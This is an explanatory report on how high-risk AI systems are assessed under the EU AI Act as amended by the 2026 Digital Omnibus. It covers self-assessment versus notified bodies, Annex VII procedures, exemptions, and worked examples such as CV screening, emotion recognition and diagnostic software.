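# When high-risk AI systems are independently assessed: conformity assessment, external audit and internal audit before and after deployment

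## What a conformity assessment is and where it falls in a system's life

A conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product, service or system meets specified requirements. Manufacturers in the European Union have long had to complete one before selling toys, lifts, pressure equipment or medical devices. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024, extends the practice to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, or if it is tied to the safety of certain regulated products. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV-sorting software for recruiters, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

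The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system (or has it developed) and releases it under its own name. The organisation that then uses the system is the deployer. Release means either placing the system on the market, which is its first supply in the EU, or putting it into service, which is its first use for the intended purpose. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the high-risk duties but kept the rule that the assessment comes before release.

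### How the EU checks ordinary products

The AI Act takes its method from EU product law, which explains much of what looks odd about it for software. According to the *Blue Guide* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on product rules, legislators at first wrote every technical detail into the law, usually because they doubted businesses' rigour on health and safety. In some sectors public authorities issued the certificates themselves. Writing laws this way was slow because member states had to agree unanimously until 1986.

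In 1979 the EU's Court of Justice held, in the *Cassis de Dijon* case, that a member state could bar another state's goods only for failing "essential requirements". Governments responded in 1985 with the New Approach, under which the law states only the essential requirements and European standards bodies work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary. Following them gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity, and a manufacturer who departs from them must show by other means that the product meets the essential requirements. National authorities therefore had to admit goods they could not vouch for, so in 1989 and 1990 the Council added common procedures for assessing conformity. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 combined these procedures with rules on accrediting assessors and on market surveillance, in which national authorities check products.

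According to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, a manufacturer analyses the product's risks, checks the product against the applicable rules and records the results in the technical documentation. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets the rules, and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though many buyers take it for an official seal of approval. No central EU body grants permission to use it, according to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance. The mark applies only to the product as it was when it reached the market. National authorities may check the product afterwards and demand the supporting documents, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years.

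The Commission had a practical reason for regulating AI this way. Many AI systems are part of products that already undergo an assessment, and the Commission wanted from the start to avoid assessing such products twice, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work at Germany's national accreditation body and doubt that procedures designed for other products always suit the risks of AI.

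### Who assesses, and what counts as an assessment

In a first-party assessment the manufacturer examines its own product, and in a third-party assessment an independent organisation examines it. When EU law requires a third-party assessment, the organisation must be one that a member state has designated, called a notified body. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product in both cases.

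EU legislators choose these arrangements from eight procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself. Under module B, a notified body examines a specimen or a design, and a further module then covers production. Under module H, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system, and the variant H1 adds an examination of the design. Jacobs and colleagues find that the AI Act's third-party procedure (Annex VII) largely mirrors H1. Under the Act's other procedure, internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system. Providers follow this procedure for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists.

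That choice does not fit well with the Commission's own advice. The European Union's *Blue Guide* presents module A as the option for products of simple design that pose a low risk to the public, and the AI systems in question are by definition high-risk. The guide has no legal force, so the mismatch is not a legal defect, but self-assessment of such systems needs some justification other than simplicity. One possible justification in the guide is that the knowledge of how to test new and complex products often stays inside the manufacturer. For those products, the guide suggests modules that allow an accredited in-house body. Such a body may do nothing except conformity assessment, must be independent of the design, production and commercial departments, and must prove the same competence as an outside assessor. Annex VI, which the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) reproduces in its guide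 for providers, contains no comparable condition. It specifies what the provider must verify but not which of its staff should do it.

People also use "assessment", "audit", "test" and "evaluation" loosely, and usage varies between fields. An evaluation, in the broad sense, is any measurement of how a system behaves, with or without a pass mark. A test measures behaviour against a criterion. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. An audit is a structured review against stated criteria by people who did not do the work being reviewed. Auditors may examine records and procedures as much as the system itself. A conformity assessment can use all of these as evidence, but it must end in a conclusion about whether the legal requirements are met.

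For a tool that ranks job applicants, measuring how often it ranks qualified people near the bottom is an evaluation. The evaluation becomes a test when there is a limit to meet, for example that this happens to no more than 5% of qualified applicants in any age group. Reviewers are auditing when they ask whether the team set the 5% limit before or after it saw the results. The conformity assessment determines whether the tool, with its data, logs, instructions and controls, satisfies the Act.

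### The requirements in outline

An assessor, whether inside or outside the provider, checks a high-risk system against seven articles of the Act. In the amended text, as it appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they come to this:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider must evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
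- Data (Article 10): the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- Technical documentation (Article 11): the provider must draw up, before release, a file that demonstrates compliance, and must keep it up to date.
- Logging (Article 12): the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
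- Transparency (Article 13): deployers must receive instructions that let them interpret the output and that state the system's accuracy and known limitations.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge of a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout its lifecycle.

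The question of whether a system can keep logs has a nearly yes-or-no answer, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether its data are "sufficiently representative" or its remaining risk is "acceptable". Harmonised standards should reduce such disagreement, though the legislators conceded in the Omnibus's recitals that the standards were late. Until they exist, the outcome depends a good deal on who makes the judgement and how much that person knows about how the system was developed.

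### One timeline

*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum and the software company OneTrust, identifies two occasions for an assessment, before release and after a substantial modification. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The table shows where these occasions fall among the other checks in a system's life. Its order is simplified, because real projects often repeat stages.

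| Stage | What happens | Provider's own check | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Provider fixes the intended purpose and main design | Risk analysis; design control and verification | None as a rule |
| Data collection | Provider selects, labels and cleans data | Search for biases and gaps | None as a rule |
| Training | Provider fits and tunes the model | Interim tests, as appropriate | None as a rule |
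| Testing | Provider measures performance | Tests against thresholds fixed beforehand | None as a rule |
| Assessment | Provider completes the technical documentation | Internal control | Notified body, for some systems |
| Release | Provider signs the declaration and affixes the CE mark | Final responsibility for compliance | Importers and distributors verify the mark and papers |
| Use | Deployers run the system | Post-market monitoring: collecting and reviewing experience from use | Authorities may demand documents and logs |
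| Modification | Provider or another party changes the system | New assessment if the change is substantial | Notified body again, where the procedure involves one |
| Withdrawal | Provider withdraws, disables or recalls the system | Investigation of causes, where there is a risk | Authorities receive notice of risks |

The right-hand column is nearly empty for the first four rows. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before release from its scope, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Yet several requirements concern those activities. Article 10 governs the data sets a provider uses to develop the system. Article 9 calls for testing, as appropriate, "at any time throughout the development process". Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures that must include examinations before, during and after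 development. These requirements are compatible with the exclusion because a developer must provide evidence of this work only if it releases the system. It must then show at release that it did the work properly, so it cannot wait until release to start.

The product model of conformity assessment fits AI imperfectly. Manufacturers of physical goods assess conformity during design and again during production, because a lift built to a sound design can still be faulty. Software has hardly any production phase, since every copy of a trained model is identical. Most faults that can arise before release therefore arise in design, which for AI has to include choosing the data and training the model, and outsiders seldom see these stages.

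### The gap between design and verification

The gap between design and verification is the time that passes, and the information that is lost, between a design decision and the first independent check of it. If a provider chooses its training data in January and a notified body examines the system in November, the gap for that decision is ten months. If the provider assesses the system itself, with no independent party involved, the gap continues after release until an authority, a customer or an outside researcher happens to examine the system, and perhaps none ever will.

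The loss of information is harder to measure than the delay. By November the engineer who rejected an alternative data source may have left, and the reasons may survive only in a chat log. Providers have to record some of this, because the data governance practices required by Article 10 must cover design choices and assumptions about what the data represent. The quality management system should also include procedures for keeping records. But Article 11 requires only that the technical documentation exist before release, so a team can meet that deadline by assembling the file in the last few weeks, partly from memory. Such a file shows an assessor what the team decided but may include little about the alternatives it considered.

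A fault usually takes more work to repair the later it is found. Suppose a company builds a CV-sorting tool for employers across a whole country and trains it on past applications to offices in three large cities. Few of those applicants had vocational qualifications, so the tool ranks people with such qualifications erratically. If the company notices the shortage during data collection, it can fix the problem by gathering more records. After training, it must also retrain, retune and retest the model. If its test data came from the same three offices, it may not notice the fault at all, because the accuracy figures will look fine. If it finds the fault during the conformity assessment, it must also produce new documentation, put new accuracy figures in the instructions and probably delay the launch.

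Problems found after release have even greater consequences. Under Article 20, if the company has reason to think a system does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the repair amounts to a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment. By then, employers will have rejected applicants whom a better tool would have ranked higher, and retraining the model will not help those applicants.

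Late repairs take more work because each stage builds on the one before, so everything in between has to be redone. How much more work depends on the system. A small model may retrain overnight, and some faults, such as a badly chosen cut-off score, are easy to correct at any stage. Other faults appear only when real people use the system, so early checks can't catch them. Checking early is most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse and can be examined when they are made, which often include the choice of training data.

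The developer's own staff are best placed to check such decisions in time. They have access to the data, the code and the colleagues who made the decisions months before a notified body would begin its assessment. But they share an employer with those colleagues, and that employer wants to release the system. If a separate team inside the company can be independent enough for its review to count as the first independent check, audits during development could close much of the gap. If it cannot, those audits may still catch faults early and leave a better record for later assessors, but the gap remains until someone outside the company assesses the system. This report therefore needs to examine the evidence on whether earlier internal checks can replace an outside check or only prepare for it.

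## Which systems need an outside assessor before release

For most of the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists, nobody outside the provider has to examine a system before release. The Act requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain products whose own law already demands one. Article 6 determines whether a system is high-risk, and Article 43 determines who assesses it. A provider can work through the two articles as a series of questions:

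1. Does one of the product laws in Annex I cover the system, as a product in its own right or as a safety component of one, and does that law require a third-party assessment of the product? If so, the system is high-risk and the provider follows the product law's procedure.
2. If not, does the system's intended purpose appear in Annex III, the list of sensitive uses? If it does not, the Act requires no conformity assessment.
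3. If it does, can the provider show that the system poses no significant risk (Article 6(3))? If so, the system is not high-risk and needs no assessment.
4. If the provider cannot show this, is the use biometric (point 1 of Annex III)? Providers of all other listed systems (points 2 to 8) use internal control.
5. If the use is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt where standards are missing? A provider that has done so may choose between internal control and a notified body. Any other provider needs a notified body.

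Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, and national market surveillance authorities supervise those decisions, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a company promotes a general-purpose assistant for all kinds of personnel work, a line in the terms of service that rules out recruitment will not keep the assistant out of the high-risk category. The guidelines are a draft and are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards them as a strong indication of how the Commission will approach classification.

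### Biometrics and the other listed uses

Point 1 of Annex III covers three kinds of biometric system. Remote identification systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Categorisation systems sort people into groups by their bodies or behaviour, and emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from the same sort of data. A system that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check at a login, is not covered.

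Whether a high-risk biometric system needs an outside assessor depends on standards. The European Commission's *Article 43* page lists four situations in which the provider must use a notified body: no standard or common specification exists; the provider has applied the standard only in part or not at all; a common specification exists but the provider has not applied it; or the EU has published the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part. Every high-risk biometric system therefore needs an outside assessor until standards or specifications exist, after which a provider that follows them in full can do without one.

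The reasoning seems to be that a detailed standard leaves less room for judgement when a provider assesses its own system. But a standard on representative data may prescribe a method and still let the provider decide what is sufficient.

Points 2 to 8 cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Providers of these systems always use internal control, whether or not standards exist. This is a little odd, because when no standard exists, a biometrics provider needs an outside assessor, while a credit-scoring provider judges its own system against the open wording of the law.

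Recital 125 of the Act explains this choice by noting that the available assessors know product safety but have less experience with other kinds of risk. It describes the limit on outside assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to points 2 to 8 by delegated act, without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could delay the change for a long time, because few organisations will train assessors for credit or recruitment systems while no law requires anyone to hire them.

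### Police, migration and EU institutions

A biometrics provider can normally choose any notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under Article 74, the market surveillance authority for police, immigration and asylum systems is the national data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

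This arrangement applies only when a biometric system goes through the notified-body procedure, so a provider of facial recognition that has fully applied the standards can assess the system itself, even if the customer is a police force. Points 6 and 7 of Annex III also include police and migration tools that use no biometrics, such as systems that estimate the risk of reoffending or help officials examine asylum applications. Providers of these tools use internal control. A police force that develops such a tool for its own use is the provider, so it assesses its own system.

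Where the authority acts as the notified body, it will later supervise a system that it approved. It will know the system well, but it may be slow to conclude that its own approval was a mistake.

### AI in regulated products

Section A of Annex I contains laws built on the EU's common framework for products, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B contains laws for sectors with their own approval systems, such as cars and aviation. In both sections, an AI system is high-risk only if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

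A safety component is a component meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would cause danger. The European Commission's draft uses household gas appliances as an example. An AI system that tunes combustion to save fuel is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A system that learns when the family is at home and adjusts the heating is not, because the worst outcome is discomfort or a higher bill.

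The Omnibus added a similar distinction to Article 6, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). AI used solely for convenience, performance or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also removed from the high-risk category any product that needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

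For products in Section A, Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow the product law's procedure and to include the AI Act's requirements in it. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, which made it unclear whether those laws "require" such an assessment and therefore whether the AI system is high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued that the system is high-risk, since Article 43 contains a rule for these manufacturers that would otherwise have no purpose. The Commission took the same view in its draft guidelines, relying partly on a recital in the 2025 regulation on toy safety.

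The Omnibus clarified that high-risk status does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a third-party procedure. If the product law allows self-assessment based on standards, the manufacturer may still use that option, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A toy with an AI safety component can therefore be high-risk and still be sold without a third-party assessment.

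The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This changes which law sets the AI requirements more than who checks compliance. According to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, the regulation requires an outside assessor for machine-learning components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For certain other listed machines, manufacturers may do the assessment themselves if they apply harmonised standards.

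### Exits from the assessment

The broadest exemption is Article 6(3), which applies when a provider finds that its listed system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A provider cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing someone's data to evaluate personal aspects of them, as many recruitment and credit tools do.

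No outsider has to confirm the provider's finding. The provider must document it before release, give the document to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but cut items from the entry in Annex VIII, including the short summary of the provider's grounds. A researcher or journalist who consults the register will therefore see which condition the provider relied on, but not why. A wrong finding matters more than a poor self-assessment because it removes the requirements themselves, including those on data, testing and human oversight.

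Products whose law requires no third party leave the high-risk category without any such finding. A maker of low-risk medical devices that may declare conformity alone has no high-risk duties for the AI inside them, although medical device law still applies in full. (If the AI also serves a use listed in Annex III, it can be high-risk on that ground.)

Article 46 provides an exemption that only postpones the assessment. A market surveillance authority may authorise a high-risk system for use in its own country, for a limited period, while the assessment is still under way. The reasons must be exceptional: public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after use. If the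 market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

The authority may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The emergency route therefore requires an outside judgement of systems under points 2 to 8, though probably a hurried one, while the ordinary route requires none. The Omnibus did not amend this article. For products in Section A, only the emergency exceptions in the product's own law apply.

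### Systems built on general-purpose models

The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, responsible for pre-release third-party assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises (Article 75(1e)). The office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

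The AI Office's role in assessing systems before release is narrow in practice. It applies only where Article 43 already requires a third party, and for systems built on a company's own model, the law excludes regulated products. This leaves little besides biometric systems. If a model developer builds a recruitment tool on its own model, the AI Office will supervise the tool after release, but the developer still assesses it alone beforehand.

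The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the ordinary arrangement because private assessors have contracts with the companies they assess. Under Article 75(1e), the provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission delegates the work and may withdraw it from a body that performs badly, which should weaken an assessor's motive to please the provider.

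### Three systems worked through

**A CV-screening tool** ranks job applicants for employers. No product law in Annex I covers it, but point 4 of Annex III lists recruitment. The tool still falls in that category when a manager makes the final decision, if it materially influences the decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply either, because ranking applicants by their suitability is profiling. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might count as performing a narrow procedural task and so be exempt.

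The ranking tool is therefore high-risk, and its provider must use internal control, whether or not it follows standards and whatever model the tool is built on. The provider may hire an outside reviewer, but the law does not require one, and the review would not replace the provider's own assessment. If the provider trained the tool on applications to offices in three large cities and planned to sell it nationwide, only its own staff or people it hired would be obliged to check before release whether the tool worked for offices elsewhere.

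A company sells camera software that infers shoppers' moods from their faces. Article 5 of the Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so the company could not sell the same software for monitoring cashiers. When used on shoppers, the software falls under point 1 of Annex III. Software that judges mood from the wording of written complaints would not, because the definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. The company probably can't use the exemption in Article 6(3), because inferring a person's mood from their face is likely to be profiling.

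The type of assessment then depends on standards. If the company has applied them in full, it may choose internal control. If it has not, or if none exist, it needs a notified body. It can choose the body itself, unless it built the software on its own general-purpose model, in which case the AI Office is responsible for the assessment.

heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft guidelines treat emotion detection from heart rate in smartwatches as high-risk. But a smartwatch is also radio equipment, and under the Omnibus, a listed system that is also covered by a Section A law must follow that law's procedure. The European Commission notes in its draft that radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess safety themselves, even without standards. It is unclear whether the emotion detector still needs assessment by a notified body. This seems to depend on whether radio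 equipment law covers the detector or only the watch.

Diagnostic software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans is a medical device in its own right. The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis is in at least class IIa, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess standard devices in class IIa or above. The software therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk.

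Because medical devices remain in Section A, the manufacturer follows the medical device procedure. According to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, manufacturers of class IIb and III devices can generally choose whether the notified body assesses the quality management system and technical documentation, or examines a specimen and then verifies the products. The notified body checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements as part of the same procedure. The manufacturer cannot avoid outside assessment in the ways open to the other two companies, since applying standards does not remove the need for a notified body and Article 6(3) covers only systems listed in Annex III.

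### Does AI-specific risk decide who gets an outside assessor?

The tumour software gets an outside assessor because medical device law already required one for software of its class. How the model learns, how opaque it is and how it might fail do not directly affect the decision. Jacobs and colleagues consider this a basic flaw in how the Act treats products, because adding AI can make a product more dangerous, or dangerous in new ways, yet the Act takes the product's risk class from laws mostly written without AI in mind. Adding an AI safety component does not trigger third-party assessment if the product did not already need it. Jacobs and colleagues cite recital 64 of the Act as an acknowledgement that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

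The legislators accepted this to spare manufacturers two assessments of the same product. The aim is reasonable, and legislators can adapt product laws, as they did with the machinery rule on self-evolving components and the medical device rule on software. But Jacobs and colleagues argue that most of the other laws in Section A contain nothing comparable, and that even the machinery rule does not cover every kind of AI.

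Jacobs and colleagues' most serious example is the custom-made medical device. The Medical Devices Regulation requires no third-party assessment for such devices, except for class III implants. Custom-made software that guides treatment could therefore belong to class III, where an error may kill the patient, and still not need assessment by a notified body. Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes a product's AI high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment, so the software is also exempt from the Act's requirements on data, testing and oversight. The Act has no fallback rule for this case, and Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the legislators did not intend the result. There are probably few such systems for now, because a custom-made device is made to a written prescription for a particular patient, but the number could grow if AI makes personalised medical software common.

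The Omnibus has made several of their other examples out of date. They discuss machinery as a Section A product, which it no longer is. They also object that some product procedures examine the product but ignore the manufacturer's quality management system. This omission matters for AI because a single inspection cannot show how a company will handle a system that changes or behaves unexpectedly. The final Article 43(3) adds an assessment of the quality management system. The Commission's proposal had made them fear that the Omnibus would also drop the provisions on examining the technical documentation and testing the AI system itself, but the adopted text keeps those provisions.

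The new wording leaves it unclear whether every manufacturer needs a notified body to assess its quality management system. The added assessment uses provisions written for a notified body, but the same paragraph lets some manufacturers proceed without one. Recital 20 of the Omnibus suggests that these manufacturers can still assess themselves. If so, the added assessment would apply only to manufacturers that already had an outside assessor. The Omnibus did not address custom-made medical devices.

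## What the outside assessor examines before release

A notified body that assesses a biometric system follows the procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body decides whether the provider's quality management system meets Article 17 and whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements. The provider must apply for each decision separately. Manufacturers of regulated products follow the procedures in their own product laws, but the Omnibus has added most of Annex VII to them.

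### Reviewing how the provider works

In the first application (point 3 of the annex), the provider asks the notified body to approve its quality management system. The provider must document everything that Article 17 requires and describe how it keeps the quality management system effective. It must also list the AI systems it develops under these procedures and attach the technical documentation for each one. On a literal reading, a company with only one product cannot have its procedures reviewed until it has designed, trained and tested that product, because the technical documentation describes that work.

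The provider also declares that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, presumably so that it cannot collect several opinions and use the most favorable one. The notified body then gives its decision with reasons.

Annex VII gives little detail on how the notified body should reach this decision. Module H1, the product-law procedure that the annex largely follows, is more specific. Under the 2008 EU decision that defines the modules, an H1 audit must include a visit to the manufacturer's premises, and at least one auditor must have experience of assessing the technology in question. Point 3 of Annex VII contains neither condition, though the Act sets general competence requirements for notified bodies. The notified body's right to enter the places where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems appears only in point 5, on surveillance after approval.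 A careful notified body would probably still visit before approval, since written procedures can't show whether anyone follows them.

An outside assessor may see a company's later products earlier in their development. By the time the company starts designing its second system, the notified body has already approved the team's procedures and audits them periodically, so an auditor might see the team working on an unfinished system. But the company has to tell the notified body about the new system only when it intends to add it to the approved list, and no rule requires the auditor to examine design decisions while the team can still easily change them.

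### Documents, data, tests and finally the model

In the second application (point 4), the provider requests an assessment of the system it intends to release. It must first finish the technical documentation that Annex IV prescribes, including its test results and its plan for monitoring the system after release. Module H1 requires the manufacturer to send both applications to the same notified body, but Annex VII allows "a notified body of their choice" for the second, so a provider could apparently use two. Using one would be better, because a body that has audited a company's testing procedures can better judge its test results.

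Small and medium-sized companies may submit the documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. An assessor may therefore receive less detail from these companies at first and need to ask for more.

Annex VII then sets the order in which the notified body gets access to the system:

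1. The notified body examines the technical documentation in every case.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data sets for training, validation and testing, as far as its task requires. The provider may grant this access remotely, for example through an interface that lets the assessor query the data.
3. It may ask the provider for further evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
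4. It gets access to the model and its relevant parameters (the numerical values that the model learned in training) only as a last resort. The access must be necessary, the notified body must have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and it must give reasons for its request. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

The data come early in this order, which is sensible because the choice of training data is hard to reverse. For example, the company from the previous section that sells mood-recognition cameras to shops may say in its documentation that its training faces are balanced by age. An assessor with access to the data can check this by counting the faces in each age group, but still depends on the company's records to learn which other sources it rejected.

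A rule on sensitive data may limit what the assessor can examine. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to replace a similar provision, lets providers use data on matters such as ethnicity or health to find and correct biases when no other data will do. Other parties may not access these data, and the notified body seems to be another party, so it is unclear how this condition fits with the body's right to full access. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so they may lawfully be gone before the assessor arrives. The assessor would then have to rely on the provider's account of its own bias test or repeat the test with data from elsewhere.

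Under the rule on tests, the assessor starts with the provider's results and does not have to run the system if they are convincing. Relying on those results is risky when the test data share a flaw with the training data, as when the maker of the CV-sorting tool took both from the same three offices. An assessor who compares the two data sets should notice the overlap, but one who reads only the test report may miss it.

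The notified body can get access to the model only after exhausting its other options, probably to protect trade secrets. Annex VII does not specify who decides whether it has done so, so a provider could dispute the request and cause delay. That would be risky for the provider, because an unconvinced notified body can refuse the certificate. The greater danger is that the notified body never asks for access. Tests of a system's outputs can miss some faults, and a notified body that has found nothing wrong has little reason to request more.

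Some requirements need less examination because the law presumes that the system meets them. Following harmonised standards creates such a presumption, and AESIA describes another for data in Article 42. If a provider trains and tests a system on data that reflect the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting of its use, the system counts as meeting the rule that data must suit that setting. This probably saves the assessor little work, since someone still has to judge whether the data reflect the setting. The Omnibus also added a cybersecurity presumption to the Act for systems that meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

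### Certificate, refusal and retraining

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate (point 4.6). The certificate identifies the system and states the examination's conclusions and any conditions on the certificate's validity. It must also contain the information others need to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, control it in use. The same notified body must assess any later change that could affect compliance.

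If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. AESIA adds that the provider may appeal, but may not apply again without changing the system or the documentation. Notified bodies may reject an application at the start if they can see that the product would not pass.

If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying for a new assessment, and the assessor must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data. Gaps in the instructions or documentation do not require retraining, and the provider can usually fix them without changing the model.

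How long the assessment takes depends on the notified body, and notified bodies have little experience with AI systems so far. For medical devices in Spain, AESIA puts the average time from application to approval at 6 to 12 months, and reports that it has recently reached 18. Suppose the camera company chose its training faces in January, included few people over 70, and applied in November. If the assessment takes 6 to 12 months, the refusal arrives between May and the following November. Collecting and labelling new faces, retraining and retesting might take another three months, and then the second assessment begins. If both assessments take equally long, the company releases the product 15 to 27 months after it first applied. The second may go faster because the assessor already knows the system. Still, a colleague who counted the faces by age group in January could have found the shortage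 within days, before anyone trained a model on them.

As worded, the rule requires retraining before any new application for assessment, even where a cheaper remedy might work. Whether data are representative depends on the system's intended purpose, so a provider could in principle fix some data shortages by narrowing that purpose, for example by excluding shops with mostly elderly customers.

Because such a refusal is costly, providers have good reason to have someone check the training data early. But a provider that uses internal control, such as the maker of a CV-screening tool, never faces one.

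### How the product procedures compare

The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) explains whether each module covers design, production or both. A complete procedure must cover both phases.

| Procedure | Phase | What happens | Does an assessor examine the organisation? | Does an assessor examine the product or system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
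| B: type examination | Design | Notified body examines a specimen, the technical documentation, or both | No | Yes |
| C: conformity to type | Production | Manufacturer ensures that its products match the approved type | No | No, but variants C1 and C2 add product checks |
| F: product verification | Production | Notified body tests every product, or a statistical sample, against the approved type | No | Yes |
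| G: unit verification | Both | Notified body examines and tests each individual product | No | Yes |
| H: full quality assurance | Both | Notified body audits the quality system for design, production and testing | Yes | Only sample documentation, to judge the manufacturer's ability |
| H1: full quality assurance with design examination | Both | As in H, and the notified body also examines the design | Yes | Yes, through its documentation and supporting evidence |
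| AI Act, Annex VII | Design, development and testing | Notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation | Yes | Yes, with access to data and, if necessary, its own tests |

The production modules add little for AI software because every copy of a trained model is identical, so the assessment depends almost entirely on the design examination under module B. Legislators can choose among three forms of this examination: the assessor examines a complete specimen, the documentation together with specimens of critical parts, or the documentation alone. Under the third form, an assessor could approve a design without seeing the product work.

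Manufacturers can also combine module B with module D, under which the notified body audits their quality system, but only for production and final inspection. This audit would miss most of the decisions that matter for AI, because data selection and training happen before production.

Unit verification under module G suits complicated, customised products made in very small numbers, such as turbines. It could also suit an AI system built for one customer, since the assessor examines that specific system. But the assessor would not look at how the manufacturer organises its development work or deals with problems that appear later.

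Under Module H, the notified body reads the technical documentation for one model in each product category to check whether the manufacturer can identify the legal requirements and carry out the necessary tests, but it does not certify the design of any individual product. Module H1 adds a design certificate, which the notified body bases on documents and evidence such as results from the manufacturer's own laboratory. Annex VII goes further by giving the assessor access to data sets and, as a last resort, to the model, and by requiring it to run its own tests where the provider's are unsatisfactory.

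In 2009, the European Commission treated all the modules as legally equivalent because, although their methods differ, they are supposed to lead to the same level of conformity. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI. They found that modules B, C, F and G include no mandatory audit of the manufacturer's quality management, and that many product laws in Section A of Annex I offer these modules. Module H1, the closest to Annex VII, is available only for lifts and cableways.

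A household boiler with AI-controlled combustion illustrates this under the original Act. According to the mapping, a manufacturer that mass-produces gas appliances needs a type examination under module B, followed by module C2, D, E or F. If it chose B and F, the notified body would examine the design and then test finished boilers. Article 43(3) already required the notified body to examine the AI system's technical documentation too, with access to data and tests. But nobody had to examine how the manufacturer developed its AI, or how the manufacturer would respond if the software began to misread the flame in older houses.

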